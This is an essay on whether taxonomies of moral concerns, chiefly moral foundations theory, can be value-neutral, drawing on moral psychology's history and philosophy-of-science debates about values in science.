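# Can a taxonomy of moral concerns be neutral?

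## Lists of moral concerns and the claim that they only describe

A taxonomy of moral concerns is a list of categories meant to cover what people treat as matters of right and wrong. Psychologists use such lists to write questionnaires, to compare cultures and political camps, and to sort the arguments in speeches and articles. One prominent list comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and their colleagues have developed since 2004. They hold that moral judgment rests on several evolved sensitivities, and they originally listed five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity).

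A list of moral concerns is meant to describe what people care about morally without judging which of those concerns are sound. There are two reasons to doubt that it can. Somebody had to choose the categories, and their values may have shaped that choice. And people who use the list only as a tool may end up accepting more than they intended.

### Where the list came from

Modern moral psychology began with a single moral concern, justice. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the field in the 1960s, studied moral development as the growth of a child's understanding of justice, and treated respect for authority and loyalty to the group as a less advanced stage of that growth. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that care for others was a separate ethic that could not be derived from justice, and Kohlberg eventually conceded the point. Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, defined the moral domain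 as justice, rights and welfare, and classed rules about other matters as social conventions.

Richard Shweder, a cultural psychologist who had done research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, thought that this tradition had studied only the concerns that secular Western societies elaborate most. He proposed three "ethics" in which people around the world talk about morality: autonomy (harm, rights, justice), community (duty, respect, loyalty) and divinity (purity, sanctity, sin). The anthropologist Alan Fiske listed four models that people use to think about their relationships: sharing in common, ranking by authority, matching like for like, and trading at a price. Haidt had worked with both men and wanted to combine their schemes. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) recount in *Moral Foundations Theory* that he could not, because Shweder was sorting what people say when they argue about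 morals and Fiske was sorting relationships.

So Haidt started again with Joseph, who was studying how ideas of virtue vary between cultures. For *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) picked five works by other scholars: two on what all cultures share, two on how cultures differ, and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates. They listed the kinds of social situation that, according to these scholars, people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad. Then they counted how many of the works mentioned each kind. All five mentioned suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy.

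Purity was not among the winners, but Haidt and Joseph added it as a fourth category because of other research, including their own, into how many cultures moralise food, sex, menstruation and the handling of corpses. They proposed group loyalty as a category only in an endnote, as the best candidate for a fifth, and their main table listed loyalty among the virtues of hierarchy. Three years later, in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) gave group loyalty its own category and explained the change in a footnote. The 2013 chapter nevertheless credits the 2004 essay with all five.

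The slip is minor, but the history behind it matters. Tallying five works is a sensible way to find candidate moral concerns, but because the people counting also chose the works, the tally is much weaker evidence that those concerns are the right ones or that they are divided correctly.

Haidt and Joseph compared moral codes to cuisines. Human beings have five kinds of taste receptor, and the world's many cuisines all have to please them. They suggested that a few innate sensitivities might likewise underlie a great variety of moral codes. Graham and colleagues define "innate" as "organized in advance of experience", and compare what is innate to the first draft of a book, which each culture then revises.

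Each category pairs a problem that human ancestors faced with the things that set off the same reaction today. Care began with the need to protect one's own children, and a picture of a baby seal can now trigger it. Fairness began with the gains from cooperation and the risk of cheats, and is now triggered when a vending machine takes someone's money and delivers nothing. Loyalty helped people form coalitions, and people now feel it towards sports teams. Authority helped them get along within hierarchies, and now applies when an employee defers to a boss. Sanctity began as a defence against disease, through disgust. Haidt and Joseph's example is American college students' reaction to a story about someone eating their own dead pet dog. Haidt later suggested a sixth category, liberty, with oppression as its opposite, and Graham and colleagues expect there are others.

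### Two senses of "morality"

The claim that a list of moral concerns describes morality without judging it relies on keeping two senses of the word "morality" apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* calls them descriptive and normative. In the descriptive sense, "morality" refers to codes of conduct that a society, a group or an individual in fact accepts, whether or not they are right to. A historian who writes that Spartan morality prized obedience is using the word in this sense and is not praising the Spartans. In the normative sense, "morality" refers to the code that all rational people would endorse under certain specified conditions. Quite possibly, no society has ever lived by that code.

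The encyclopedia offers a comparison with food. One could study what people regard as food, or what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. The first set is mixed, since people eat some things that do not nourish them and refuse many things that would. A researcher can still describe it accurately, and can report that some people eat clay without recommending it.

Moral foundations theory is about morality in the descriptive sense, but a descriptive account still requires researchers to decide which of a group's codes are moral. Every society has many codes, including law, religion and etiquette, and even small societies without writing sometimes distinguish morality from law and religion. A researcher who counted every rule a group accepts would be studying social control in general.

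A rule's content does not by itself show whether the rule is moral, because people can moralise almost anything. The encyclopedia gives the hypothetical example of someone whose upbringing convinced them that it is morally wrong for grown men to wear shorts. The psychologist Audun Dahl, whom the encyclopedia discusses at length, wants a definition that is, among other things, distinctive and descriptive. A distinctive definition separates moral judgments from other judgments about what people should do. A descriptive one can be applied without holding any particular evaluative view. It is easy to meet either requirement alone. Turiel's definition, which limits morality to justice, rights and welfare, is distinctive, but Shweder objected that it reflected the outlook of the people who drew it up.

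### What the theory's authors say about neutrality

Graham and colleagues write in the opening pages of the 2013 chapter that their project is "descriptive, not normative", and that they are not trying to say who or what is morally right or good. Three years earlier, at an Edge Foundation conference, Haidt had said that moral psychology "is a descriptive enterprise, not a normative one" (Haidt 2010, *A New Science of Morality, Part 1*). Another talk in the series, *A New Science of Morality, Part 3*, attributes to Haidt a purely descriptive science that would examine what people do in the name of morality as nonjudgmentally as possible.

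Haidt's talk also shows how hard it is to only describe. Haidt observed that Western chemists can ignore a practitioner of traditional Indian medicine who complains that they have neglected Indian chemistry, but thought that moral psychologists could not ignore an evangelical Christian who complains that they have neglected evangelical morality. Part of the reason is descriptive, since the evangelical's morality is data and a psychologist who discards it will get human beings wrong. But Haidt also asked whether the morality of educated Westerners might just be correct because they reason better, and answered with evidence that human reasoning works more to justify what people already believe than to find the truth. That is a good point about reasoning, but it is also an argument about how much confidence people should place in their own moral views, which goes beyond describing those views.

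Graham and colleagues propose judging the list by its "pragmatic validity", or scientific usefulness, rather than by whether its items are good. A theory is useful in this sense if it answers existing questions about morality and lets researchers ask new ones. Graham and colleagues doubt that the list will survive several years of testing unchanged, and they say that they do not know how many foundations there are. There may be 74, or 122, or 27 (numbers they take from a remark by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin about human values), or only five, but certainly more than one.

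This modesty does not extend to the theory, which Graham and colleagues sum up in four claims: the moral mind has an innate first draft, culture edits that draft, intuitions come before reasoning, and there are several foundations because there were several recurrent social problems. They write that psychologists would have to abandon the theory if any of the four turned out to be false. They would have no need to say this if they were offering the list only as a handy device.

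Graham and colleagues also want the list to be useful. Moral differences often lead to hostility and sometimes to violence, and they think a language for understanding moralities other than their own would help researchers, policy makers and citizens. This aim was there from the start. Haidt and Joseph ended their 2004 essay with advice on moral education and on living with disagreement. They suggested that supporters of gay marriage might persuade more conservatives by talking about order and stability than about rights. Haidt and Graham addressed researchers on social justice, who they thought had misread the motives of half the electorate, and closed with an appeal to tolerance, which they called "a great liberal moral value".

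Understanding between hostile groups is a practical aim, which people can value or not. Having such an aim does not by itself determine whether a description is neutral. Medical researchers want to cure the diseases they describe, and few people think worse of their descriptions for it. But someone who draws up a list to help liberals understand conservatives has a reason to include what conservatives care about, whether or not it belongs there.

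### The choice claim and the use claim

People who doubt that a taxonomy can be neutral may mean either of two things, which are easy to confuse.

The choice claim is that selecting a taxonomy of moral concerns is value-laden, meaning that values other than truth, accuracy or explanatory power influence the selection. In *Jonathan Haidt’s six foundations of morality*, the civic-studies scholar Levine raises a version of this claim as a possibility, that "the assumptions drive the methods, which determine the results". Levine grants that the assumptions may also yield insight that justifies them.

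Selecting a taxonomy takes at least three decisions, and values could enter at any of them:

- **What counts as moral.** Kohlberg's justice and Shweder's three ethics give very different answers to this, and a concern that falls outside the boundary never reaches the list.
- **How to divide it.** Loyalty was a virtue of hierarchy in 2004 and a category of its own in 2007, though human beings had presumably not changed in between.
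- **What to watch.** Haidt and Graham asked 1,613 people how relevant each of 15 considerations was to their moral judgments, with three items for each category. One item for sanctity was whether someone had done something disgusting. Levine points out that researchers could have looked instead at the different ways in which one person thinks about care in a single complicated situation.

Instrumental use of a taxonomy means applying it for some purpose without asserting that it is true or that its concerns deserve any weight. A mediator, for example, might use the five categories only to spot where two sides disagree. The use claim is that someone who uses a taxonomy only in this way ends up endorsing it.

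Whether a list of moral concerns reflects its maker's values is a separate question from whether it has authority over other people. A confessor's catalogue of sins reflects the confessor's values, yet an atheist can use it to predict what parishioners will feel guilty about. A list compiled by counting words in a newspaper, with no thought for what was good, might still acquire authority if schools began to grade essays by it.

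The use claim also needs a definition of endorsement, because a person who endorses a taxonomy might be accepting that it is accurate, that its items deserve the name "moral", or that the concerns on it give people reasons to act. A person can accept one of these without the others, as the case of Haidt and Joseph's students shows. The students disapproved of eating the dead dog and then struggled to say why. A psychologist may accept that an evolved sensitivity to purity produced their reaction, but consider it squeamishness and not a moral response. A philosopher may call the reaction moral, because the students condemned the act and didn't just find it unappetizing, but deny that it gives the dog's owner any reason to stop. A health inspector may see a good reason not to eat the dog without regarding the matter as moral or having any view on whether the taxonomy is accurate.

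The phrase "descriptive, not normative" covers less than it seems to. Graham and colleagues decline to say that loyalty, authority or sanctity gives anyone a reason to act, but they do assert that the theory is accurate, with reservations about the number of categories. A central purpose of Haidt and Graham's 2007 article was to persuade readers to recognise these three concerns as moral, "even if they are not your moral concerns". Although Haidt and Graham called their opponents' concerns moral, they disagreed with those opponents in the same article, predicting that marriage will be "better and stronger" where gay people gain the right to marry.

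## What it means to call a choice value-laden

Two words in the choice claim need explaining before anyone can test it: "values" and "influence".

### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

Scientists need values of some kind to tell better theories from worse ones. Epistemic values are those that serve understanding, prediction and the gathering of knowledge. *Sisyphean science* (Menon and Stegenga 2023) gives simplicity, fit with the data and fruitfulness as standard examples. All other values are non-epistemic. Moral, social and political values get most of the attention, but saving money is also a non-epistemic value.

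The border between epistemic and other values is not sharp. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes that a value is epistemic when it helps people reach the truth, and that the same value may do so in one setting but not another. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, finds this clear in principle but of limited help to working scientists, who often cannot tell which values will lead them to the truth. Moral psychologists are in this position. A list of five concerns is simpler than a list of fifty, but its simplicity is a reason to believe it only if morality has few parts, which researchers are still trying to find out. A wish to represent non-Western moralities fairly sounds political, but it may lead psychologists to evidence they would otherwise miss.

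### Four ways for values to bear on a choice

"Influence" is the more ambiguous word. In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Zina Ward distinguishes four things philosophers have meant by calling a choice value-laden.

In the rational sense, a choice is value-laden when non-epistemic values justify it. A study of the COVID-19 spike protein and a count of the ants in someone's back garden would both produce new knowledge, but the importance of human health justifies funding the protein study.

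In the motivational sense, a choice is value-laden when non-epistemic values motivate the person who makes it. A person's motives can differ from the reasons that would justify the choice. Ward imagines Peter, who becomes a vegetarian to fit in with vegetarian friends. Concern for animals and the climate would justify Peter's decision, but it did not motivate him.

A choice is value-laden in the causal sense if someone's non-epistemic values affect it, even if that person isn't the one choosing. For example, Keira, who wants to save money, lists the ten cheapest dogs at the shelter, and her son Randall picks the cutest. Randall is not thinking about money, but Keira's frugality has shaped the result. Ward's scientific example is a policy that the US National Institutes of Health adopted in 2015 because of concern that biomedical researchers had long excluded female organisms. The policy encourages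 researchers to collect and break down data by sex, and it has since affected the choices of many scientists, including some who don't know why it exists.

A choice is value-laden in what Ward calls the objectual sense when it helps or harms something of value in the world. If city commissioners build pickleball courts and this sets off a feud between local factions, their choice is value-laden in this sense, whatever they intended.

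Suppose a research team adopts the moral foundations questionnaire, which scores people on each of the theory's categories, only because it is free and widely used. Nobody on the team has a view on whether loyalty or purity deserves respect.

Choosing a questionnaire because it is free is value-laden in the motivational sense, because thrift is a non-epistemic value. Choosing it because it is widely used is harder to classify. The motive is epistemic if the research team wants to compare its scores with those of earlier studies, but not if it expects reviewers to accept a familiar questionnaire without much scrutiny. The rational sense also applies to thrift, since saving grant money is a reason to prefer a free questionnaire to an equally good one that costs money. It is only one reason among others, and a poor one if the questionnaire measures the wrong thing.

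The causal sense also covers the values of the questionnaire's makers. If Haidt and Graham's wish to help liberals understand conservatives helped put loyalty, authority and sanctity on the list, it also affected what this team will measure, just as Keira's frugality affected which dog Randall brought home. Whether the objectual sense applies depends on how the results are used. The choice affects children's education if a school board designs a civics course around the results, but it affects very little if only five people read the paper.

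A critic who calls this choice value-laden is right in at least two senses and perhaps all four, but has not yet given the team a reason for concern. The team can correctly reply that it took no side on loyalty or purity. Ward thinks many disputes about values in science are like this, with each side right about a different sense. The criticism matters only when the critic says which sense and which values are at issue, because people who doubt that a list of moral concerns is neutral are not worried about thrift.

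### Must values settle the choice?

Some philosophers hold that values have to enter into certain scientific choices. Ward calls their arguments inevitability arguments. An inevitability argument about moral taxonomies would go like this:

1. The evidence, together with epistemic values, leaves more than one taxonomy acceptable.
2. A researcher who wants to measure moral concerns has to pick one.
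3. Therefore, non-epistemic values must settle which one.

The first premise is plausible for now, since even the number of foundations is unsettled. The philosopher David Ludwig has argued more generally that scientists' concepts often depend on practical interests.

One objection to the second premise is what Magnus (2018), in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, calls the wait-and-see reply, that scientists should stay agnostic and pursue every live option until there is enough evidence to choose between them. Magnus answers that nobody can pursue everything, because training, equipment and time are limited. The wait-and-see reply has some force in moral psychology, since a team can give the same people two questionnaires, though not twenty.

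But even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz pointed out that a scientist who faces an arbitrary choice could roll a die, and that it is hard to say which moral assumptions the scientist would accept by doing so. This randomizer reply shows only that a scientist can choose without consulting their values, so values are not strictly necessary.

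Magnus thinks the reply fails. Someone who cannot decide between two restaurants may toss a coin, and their values have no influence on how it lands. But they tossed it because they wanted lunch and did not want to spend long deciding, and a full explanation of why they ate where they did would include those reasons. Magnus argues that a scientist who breaks ties with a coin has likewise made a value-driven decision to do so.

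Ward concludes that which side is right depends on the sense of "value-laden". Suppose a team chooses between Shweder's three ethics and Haidt's five foundations by tossing a coin.

If calling the choice of a taxonomy value-laden means that it affects things of value, making the choice by coin toss doesn't change that. A study that will shape a civics course will do so however the team picked its taxonomy. The randomizer reply does succeed if the claim is about motives. A team that uses Shweder's scheme because the coin landed heads has not picked it out of sympathy for community or divinity, even if it tossed the coin to avoid an argument.

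If the claim is about justification, the reply succeeds, but, as Ward observes, "only by giving up on justification altogether". If asked why it used five categories rather than three, the team can say only that the coin came down tails. Magnus might respond that the decision to toss the coin needs a justification, and that this one will be non-epistemic. Ward grants this for the sake of argument, but notes that it would take a further argument to show that the outcome inherits the values behind the procedure, which is not obvious. A court has civic reasons for drawing jurors by lot, but those are not reasons for seating any particular juror over another.

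Magnus's reply is strongest if the claim is about causes. If a wish to save time led the team to toss the coin, that wish affected the result. Ward leaves open whether a decision to randomise must always have such a cause.

A simpler reason to doubt that a coin toss keeps values out is that somebody had to choose the options. Elliott describes an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik that which theory looks best depends on which rivals are available, and that this depends in turn on the values of the people who propose theories. A coin tossed between Kohlberg's scheme and Turiel's, for example, can never select a taxonomy that includes purity. The team is then in Randall's position, choosing innocently from a list that someone else drew up for their own reasons. The team could include every published taxonomy in the draw, but psychologists with particular interests wrote those too.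 Okruhlik's argument about causes is strong, but it depends on history. It shows that values influenced the choice if they did in fact shape the options, but it doesn't show that they had to.

Magnus's second argument is harder to answer with a coin. In the 1960s the physicist Ray Davis used a large tank of tetrachloroethylene in a mine to detect neutrinos from the sun, some of which turned chlorine atoms into a form of argon. Davis could have reported marks on an instrument, argon atoms in the tank, neutrinos arriving at the Earth, or particular reactions in the sun. The further a report went beyond the instrument, the more interesting it would be, and the more ways it could be wrong.

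A psychologist with completed questionnaires has a similar range of options. She could report that people ticked certain boxes, that they think disgust is relevant to right and wrong, or that human beings have an evolved sensitivity to purity. According to Magnus, no purely epistemic rule determines how much to claim, because the duty to seek truth conflicts with the duty to avoid error. Scientists have to weigh what they would lose by being wrong against what they would lose by saying too little. Tossing a coin would not help, because every inference beyond the evidence carries this risk and they would have to toss a coin for each one.

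I find no gap in the logic that a coin could fill, but the values in question may be quite humdrum.

Magnus gives the example of a junior scientist who needs a publication to get tenure and so is tempted to report a result early. A psychologist can weigh ambition against caution without any view on whether purity matters. The choice involves moral values when a mistake will harm other people, as it might if a government planned its schools around the findings.

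### Value-free, value-neutral and value-independent

Even if values shaped the choice of a list, the list itself might contain none. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, the political philosopher Ian Carter (2021) distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethically evaluative terms. It is value-neutral if it does not imply that any one of a given set of ethical positions is better than the others. It is value-independent if someone can justify its definition on explanatory grounds alone, without appeal to ethics.

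A concept is either value-free or not, whereas neutrality comes in degrees and is always relative to a set of positions. Carter wants to measure how much freedom people have without asking how valuable their options are. That measure is value-free, but it need not be value-independent, because there may be ethical reasons for measuring freedom this way.

The same distinctions apply to moral concerns. Defining the authority category as deference to people of higher rank is value-free, but defining it as giving superiors the respect they deserve is value-laden. A list that covered only physical injuries and broken contracts could be value-free throughout and still favour one side, if its author presented it as the whole of morality. Conversely, a list that includes the evaluative word "cruelty" need not favour liberals or conservatives, since both condemn cruelty.

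To keep their project descriptive, Graham and colleagues need a list that is value-free and reasonably neutral among the moralities it covers, but it does not have to be value-independent. When the choice claim is about justification, it counts directly only against value-independence. A critic who establishes it still has to show that the values behind the choice entered the definitions or made the list favour one side.

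### Neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect

A list could favour one side because its makers intended it to, or without their intending it. Political philosophers draw this distinction for governments. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten defines neutrality of aim as a requirement that the state not adopt any policy in order to make a particular conception of the good life more or less successful. Neutrality of effect requires that the state's policies not have this effect, compared with some suitable baseline, unless the state offsets it.

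Hardly any policy is neutral in effect. Patten notes that even basic liberties disadvantage boring and unpopular ways of living, which would do better if people could not leave them. Defenders of state neutrality usually set neutrality of effect aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, though the philosopher Steven Wall has argued they do so too quickly.

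Demanding that a moral taxonomy have neutral effects would be just as unreasonable. Any list people pay attention to will probably raise the standing of some concerns relative to others, and which ones it raises depends on what it is compared with. The five foundations raise the standing of loyalty and authority compared with Kohlberg's focus on justice, but they may change nothing compared with the way people in a conservative town already talk.

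Neutrality of aim is a fairer test, but it is too easy to pass. Patten imagines legislators who have no opinion on whether the majority religion is true but give it official status because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their aim is neutral, yet they have favoured one religion. Patten therefore proposes a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. A town that opens a field to every team sport treats softball and cricket alike, even if too few residents play cricket for a game.

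Haidt and Graham gave each of their five categories three items. They also held that liberals rest their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five categories. If so, six of the fifteen items covered liberals' main concerns, while all fifteen covered concerns that conservatives hold. A psychologist therefore has to choose between treating categories equally and treating moral outlooks equally.

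Haidt and Graham at least did not contradict themselves by defending even-handedness in the name of a liberal value. Patten points out that people often have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden, and still be neutral.

### The value-free ideal

Philosophers of science have mostly argued about a stricter standard, the value-free ideal. Max Weber defended a version of it for the social sciences. In the formulation most people now discuss, which the philosopher Heather Douglas gave, social and ethical values should play as little part as humanly possible in evaluating and accepting scientific results. The ideal applies only to the step from evidence to conclusion, so values may still influence which questions scientists study, and ethics may limit how they treat their subjects.

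Matthew Brown, in *For Values in Science*, describes a near consensus among specialists against the ideal of value-free science and considers the argument from inductive risk the strongest objection. Scientists who judge whether a chemical causes cancer may raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Like everyone else, they are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, so they ought to consider how bad each mistake would be when they decide how much evidence is enough.

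Defenders of the ideal reply that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to policy makers. Brown answers that probability estimates can also be wrong, and that a report hedged enough to be safe from error is of little use, so deciding how much to hedge still requires a value judgment.

Another objection that Elliott surveys applies more directly to moral taxonomies. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has argued that some scientific claims mix description with evaluation. Nobody can test whether friendship increases well-being without deciding what well-being is, and that takes a judgment about what is good for people.

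In a recent defence of value-free science, Menon and Stegenga grant, for the sake of argument, that science can never be free of values and that it might be worse if it were. They still think scientists should act as if science should be value-free, much as governments can sensibly work towards a world peace they will never achieve. Scientists can do this by removing what Menon and Stegenga call bifurcation points, where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. They can remove these points by gathering stronger evidence or by hedging.

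Menon and Stegenga do not count every difference in concepts as a bifurcation point. If one economist measures absolute poverty and another measures relative poverty, their results conflict only if both claim to be measuring poverty as such. Similarly, one psychologist could report that conservatives have fewer moral concerns than liberals think, and another that they have more, without contradicting each other, if each said which list they had used.

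This is good advice, but Haidt and Graham could not follow it without giving up one of their aims, which was to have readers accept all five concerns as moral, not just as items on their list. Elliott adds that researchers who label their definitions carefully still have to choose which one to use. Defenders of the ideal can reply that this choice comes before the scientific reasoning starts. The philosopher Tim Lewens argued in 2025 that the case for a definition is sometimes both evaluative and part of the scientific reasoning itself. That disagreement is still open, and it bears directly on the choice of a moral taxonomy.

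Brown on one side and Menon and Stegenga on the other all say they are concerned with values as justifying reasons, which is Ward's rational sense. Evidence that Haidt had political motives would therefore not show that anyone had breached the ideal.

Philosophers disagree about what would count as meeting the value-free ideal. Brown treats the ideal as all or nothing. Elliott, in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, replies that there are many versions of it, depending on which values they exclude, whose values, and from which parts of science. Philip Kitcher's version requires only that scientists rank epistemic values above all others. A team that chose between two equally accurate taxonomies on moral grounds would satisfy Kitcher's version but violate Douglas's. Elliott would prefer philosophers to spend less time on the ideal and more on how scientists should handle the values that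 do influence their work.

### A weak and a strong choice claim

The weak version of the choice claim is that non-epistemic values have helped determine which moral taxonomies psychologists draw up and adopt, or that those choices affect things people value. This claim is about particular taxonomies, so the evidence for it has to come from their history and consequences. The claim is probably true of moral foundations theory, because its founders had practical aims.

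The strong version of the claim is that nobody can justify choosing one moral taxonomy over another without relying on non-epistemic values. A critic would have to show that evidence and epistemic values will always leave more than one taxonomy acceptable, even after much better research than psychologists have done so far, and the history of any one list cannot show that.

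## Deciding what counts as moral

Before psychologists can divide morality into three concerns or five, they have to decide what counts as moral. The strong choice claim is most plausible for this decision. More research might well show whether people treat loyalty and authority as one concern or two, but it is hard to say what finding would show that either is a moral concern.

### Form or content

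Philosophers argued about the boundary of morality for more than thirty years, starting in the 1950s. Stephen Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, begins his history of the debate with a distinction from William Frankena. "Moral" can express approval, as the opposite of "immoral", or it can classify a judgment without approving of it, as the opposite of "non-moral". Frankena and his colleagues wanted to know what separates moral rules from rules of etiquette, prudence or religion, which is a different question from whether the rules are correct.

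R. M. Hare, whose book *The Language of Morals* (1952) inspired much of the debate, defined moral principles by their form. For Hare, a moral principle has to be universalizable, meaning that it cannot name particular people. A rule for people with four left-handed grandparents qualifies, because it applies to anybody who fits the description, but a rule for Smith does not. A moral principle also has to be prescriptive, meaning that someone who accepts that they ought to do something is thereby committed to doing it. Many philosophers added that moral principles override all others, but none of these conditions limits what a moral principle can be about.

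Philippa Foot thought that a principle could be universal and acted on without being moral. Her example, as Mary Midgley recounts in *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?*, was a man who never treads on the lines between paving stones and expects everyone else to avoid them too. Foot proposed that moral principles concern human good and harm, and that they are serious. Geoffrey Warnock distinguished moral principles mainly by their content, which he took to be people's happiness, interests, needs and wants, and denied that they have to override other principles.

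Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, compared moral words with the word "rude". On her account, a man is rude when he causes offence by showing a lack of respect, for instance by keeping his hat on in someone else's house. Suppose somebody calls it rude to walk slowly up to a front door, without believing that this offends anyone. He is no longer talking about rudeness, so his claim isn't an unusual opinion about it. Foot wanted to show that moral words have limits too, and that people can't decide for themselves what counts as evidence of right and wrong, just as they can't decide for themselves what counts as evidence of a brain tumour.

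Hare answered Warnock in a 1968 review, where he said he thought it arbitrary to define morality by its content. Under such a definition, he argued, anyone who disagreed could not be making a moral judgment, and people who cared a great deal about how to live might reply that they didn't believe in making moral judgments. This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to win a moral argument by defining a word, but it has less force against a psychologist, who can study those people's convictions under another name.

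Formal definitions also had critics. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1957 that many moral judgments are neither universalizable nor prescriptive. For example, a woman may conclude that she ought to stay home with a sick parent without thinking that everyone in her position ought to. According to Stich, none of the formal conditions came close to general agreement, and proposals about content were even more controversial.

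### Is the definition itself a normative question?

The deadlock arose partly because the philosophers were asking different questions. A person who asks what morality is may want to know how people use the word, or how they ought to use it. Hare was asking about actual use. Frankena took the question to be mainly normative, and thought his colleagues too shy about proposing improvements.

He himself proposed that a code is a morality only if it asks people to consider how their actions affect others, from the others' point of view. This rules out pure egoism, but as Stich points out, Nazi ethics still counts as a morality because it required Germans to consider how their actions affected fellow Germans.

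A normative definition need not be a moral verdict. Frankena was recommending a way to use a word, and people can accept his recommendation while detesting some of the codes it covers. Whether they need moral values to accept it depends on their reasons. A philosopher, for example, might adopt the definition because it makes for a better theory. Frankena had a larger aim. He wrote that defining "moral judgment" might be part of an attempt to revise "the whole institution which we call morality", and anyone who defines the term for that purpose is doing ethics.

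### From the philosophers to the psychologists

Lawrence Kohlberg argued in his 1971 essay "From Is to Ought" that psychologists who study moral development need a philosophical position on what morality is, since otherwise they cannot tell moral development from other changes in a child's thinking. His own position was close to Hare's. He took moral judgments to be universal and impartial in form, and thought that the later stages of development met these standards better than the earlier ones. He also argued that the psychological explanation of why people come to prefer the later stages is largely the same as the philosophical explanation of why they should.

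Researchers almost certainly need some position on what they are studying. But Kohlberg had to assume much more to rank a child who appeals to justice above one who appeals to loyalty, and readers who reject his philosophy have little reason to accept the ranking.

Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel doubted his claim that young children cannot tell moral rules from conventions. To test it, Turiel needed a way to recognise a moral judgment, and he took one from philosophers. Edouard Machery and Stich describe it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. A researcher tells a child about someone who pushes another child off a swing, then asks whether this was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or long ago. The judgment counts as moral if the child says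 yes each time, and as conventional if the child thinks the act is wrong only where there is a rule against it, as with wearing pyjamas to school.

Most children drew this distinction by age four, which clearly contradicted Kohlberg's theory. They said the push was wrong because it hurt someone, and the pyjamas because they broke a rule or went against expectations. Turiel defined morality by its content, as justice, rights and welfare, which covers the push but not the pyjamas. He used the form of a judgment to detect whether it was moral.

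Turiel did not regard this definition as a stipulation, and in 1981 he wrote with Richard Shweder and Nancy Much that the meaning of "morality" is "something discovered, not stipulated". Machery and Stich read the definition as a hypothesis about which acts will produce the moral pattern of answers. On that reading, evidence could refute the definition, and it need not depend on anyone's values.

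The hypothesis depends on the soundness of the test. Turiel took his questions from a literature in which philosophers disputed every one of them, and he gave no new argument for his selection. In Turiel's defence, Stich suggests that "moral judgment" might be a term like "gold", which names a natural kind whose real features scientists discover by examining clear samples. This defence works if the features Turiel asked about reliably occur together, as they do for playground offences. But when researchers asked about whipping, slavery and other adult wrongs, many of the answers did not fit the pattern. Critics dispute those studies, and Machery and Stich consider the question open.

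Turiel also did not always rely on people's answers to decide what counted as moral. In a 1991 study with Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb, a substantial number of American students judged incest to be wrong in every country, regardless of the law. They typically appealed to custom, religion or what is natural rather than to harm or rights. These judgments passed Turiel's test for morality but did not fit his definition. The researchers kept the definition, explaining that it was more precise to reserve "moral" for prototypical cases. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it was their choice rather than a finding of the study.

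Machery and Stich also notice that Turiel and his followers sometimes show that a judgment is moral rather than conventional, and then write as though they had shown it to be true. Frankena warned against this confusion, which is one way that describing which judgments are moral can turn into endorsing them.

### Shweder in Bhubaneswar

In 1987 Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller compared orthodox Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. Only the Indians condemned a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death, and a widow who ate fish two or three times a week. The Indians considered these serious moral wrongs and regarded hardly any rules as mere conventions. Shweder concluded that Turiel's definition did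 not fit non-Western societies.

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about facts, not morality. The Indians believed the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that might lead the widow to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. People with these beliefs can condemn both meals out of concern for others' welfare.

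This reply is strong, perhaps too strong, because once harm to souls and spirits counts, almost any religious rule could be defended as a rule against harm. *What We Do When We Define Morality* (Dahl, 2023) raises a similar worry about the theory of dyadic morality, which ties all moral judgment to perceived harm. If harm means any bad consequence for anything, the claim that people condemn only what they think is harmful is close to a tautology.

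Shweder later described what he thought Turiel had left out. In a 1997 chapter, he and his colleagues sorted the reasons people in Bhubaneswar gave into his three ethics. Each ethic goes with a different idea of what a person is: an individual with preferences (autonomy), the holder of a position in a family, caste or nation (community), or the bearer of something sacred (divinity).

The widow's eating fish could be wrong under all three. Turiel's reply places it under autonomy, on the grounds that her husband's spirit suffers, but a neighbour might object because of her duty as a widow or her purity. That people condemn the meal does not show which of these reasons they have in mind.

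### Harmless offences

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) tried to remove harm from the dispute by writing stories in which nobody gets hurt. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister hide so they can kiss passionately. Someone cleans a toilet with the national flag. A man buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it.

They interviewed 360 adults and children of higher and lower social class in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, prosperous Porto Alegre and much poorer Recife. For each story they asked whether anyone was hurt, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be all right if people in one country did this often and people in another never did.

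Participants in Recife were more likely than those in Philadelphia to treat the acts as moral offences, with Porto Alegre in between. But class mattered much more than city. In all three cities, people of lower social class moralised more, and many condemned acts they had just called harmless. Researchers looking for people with a wider morality than Turiel's could have found them in Philadelphia.

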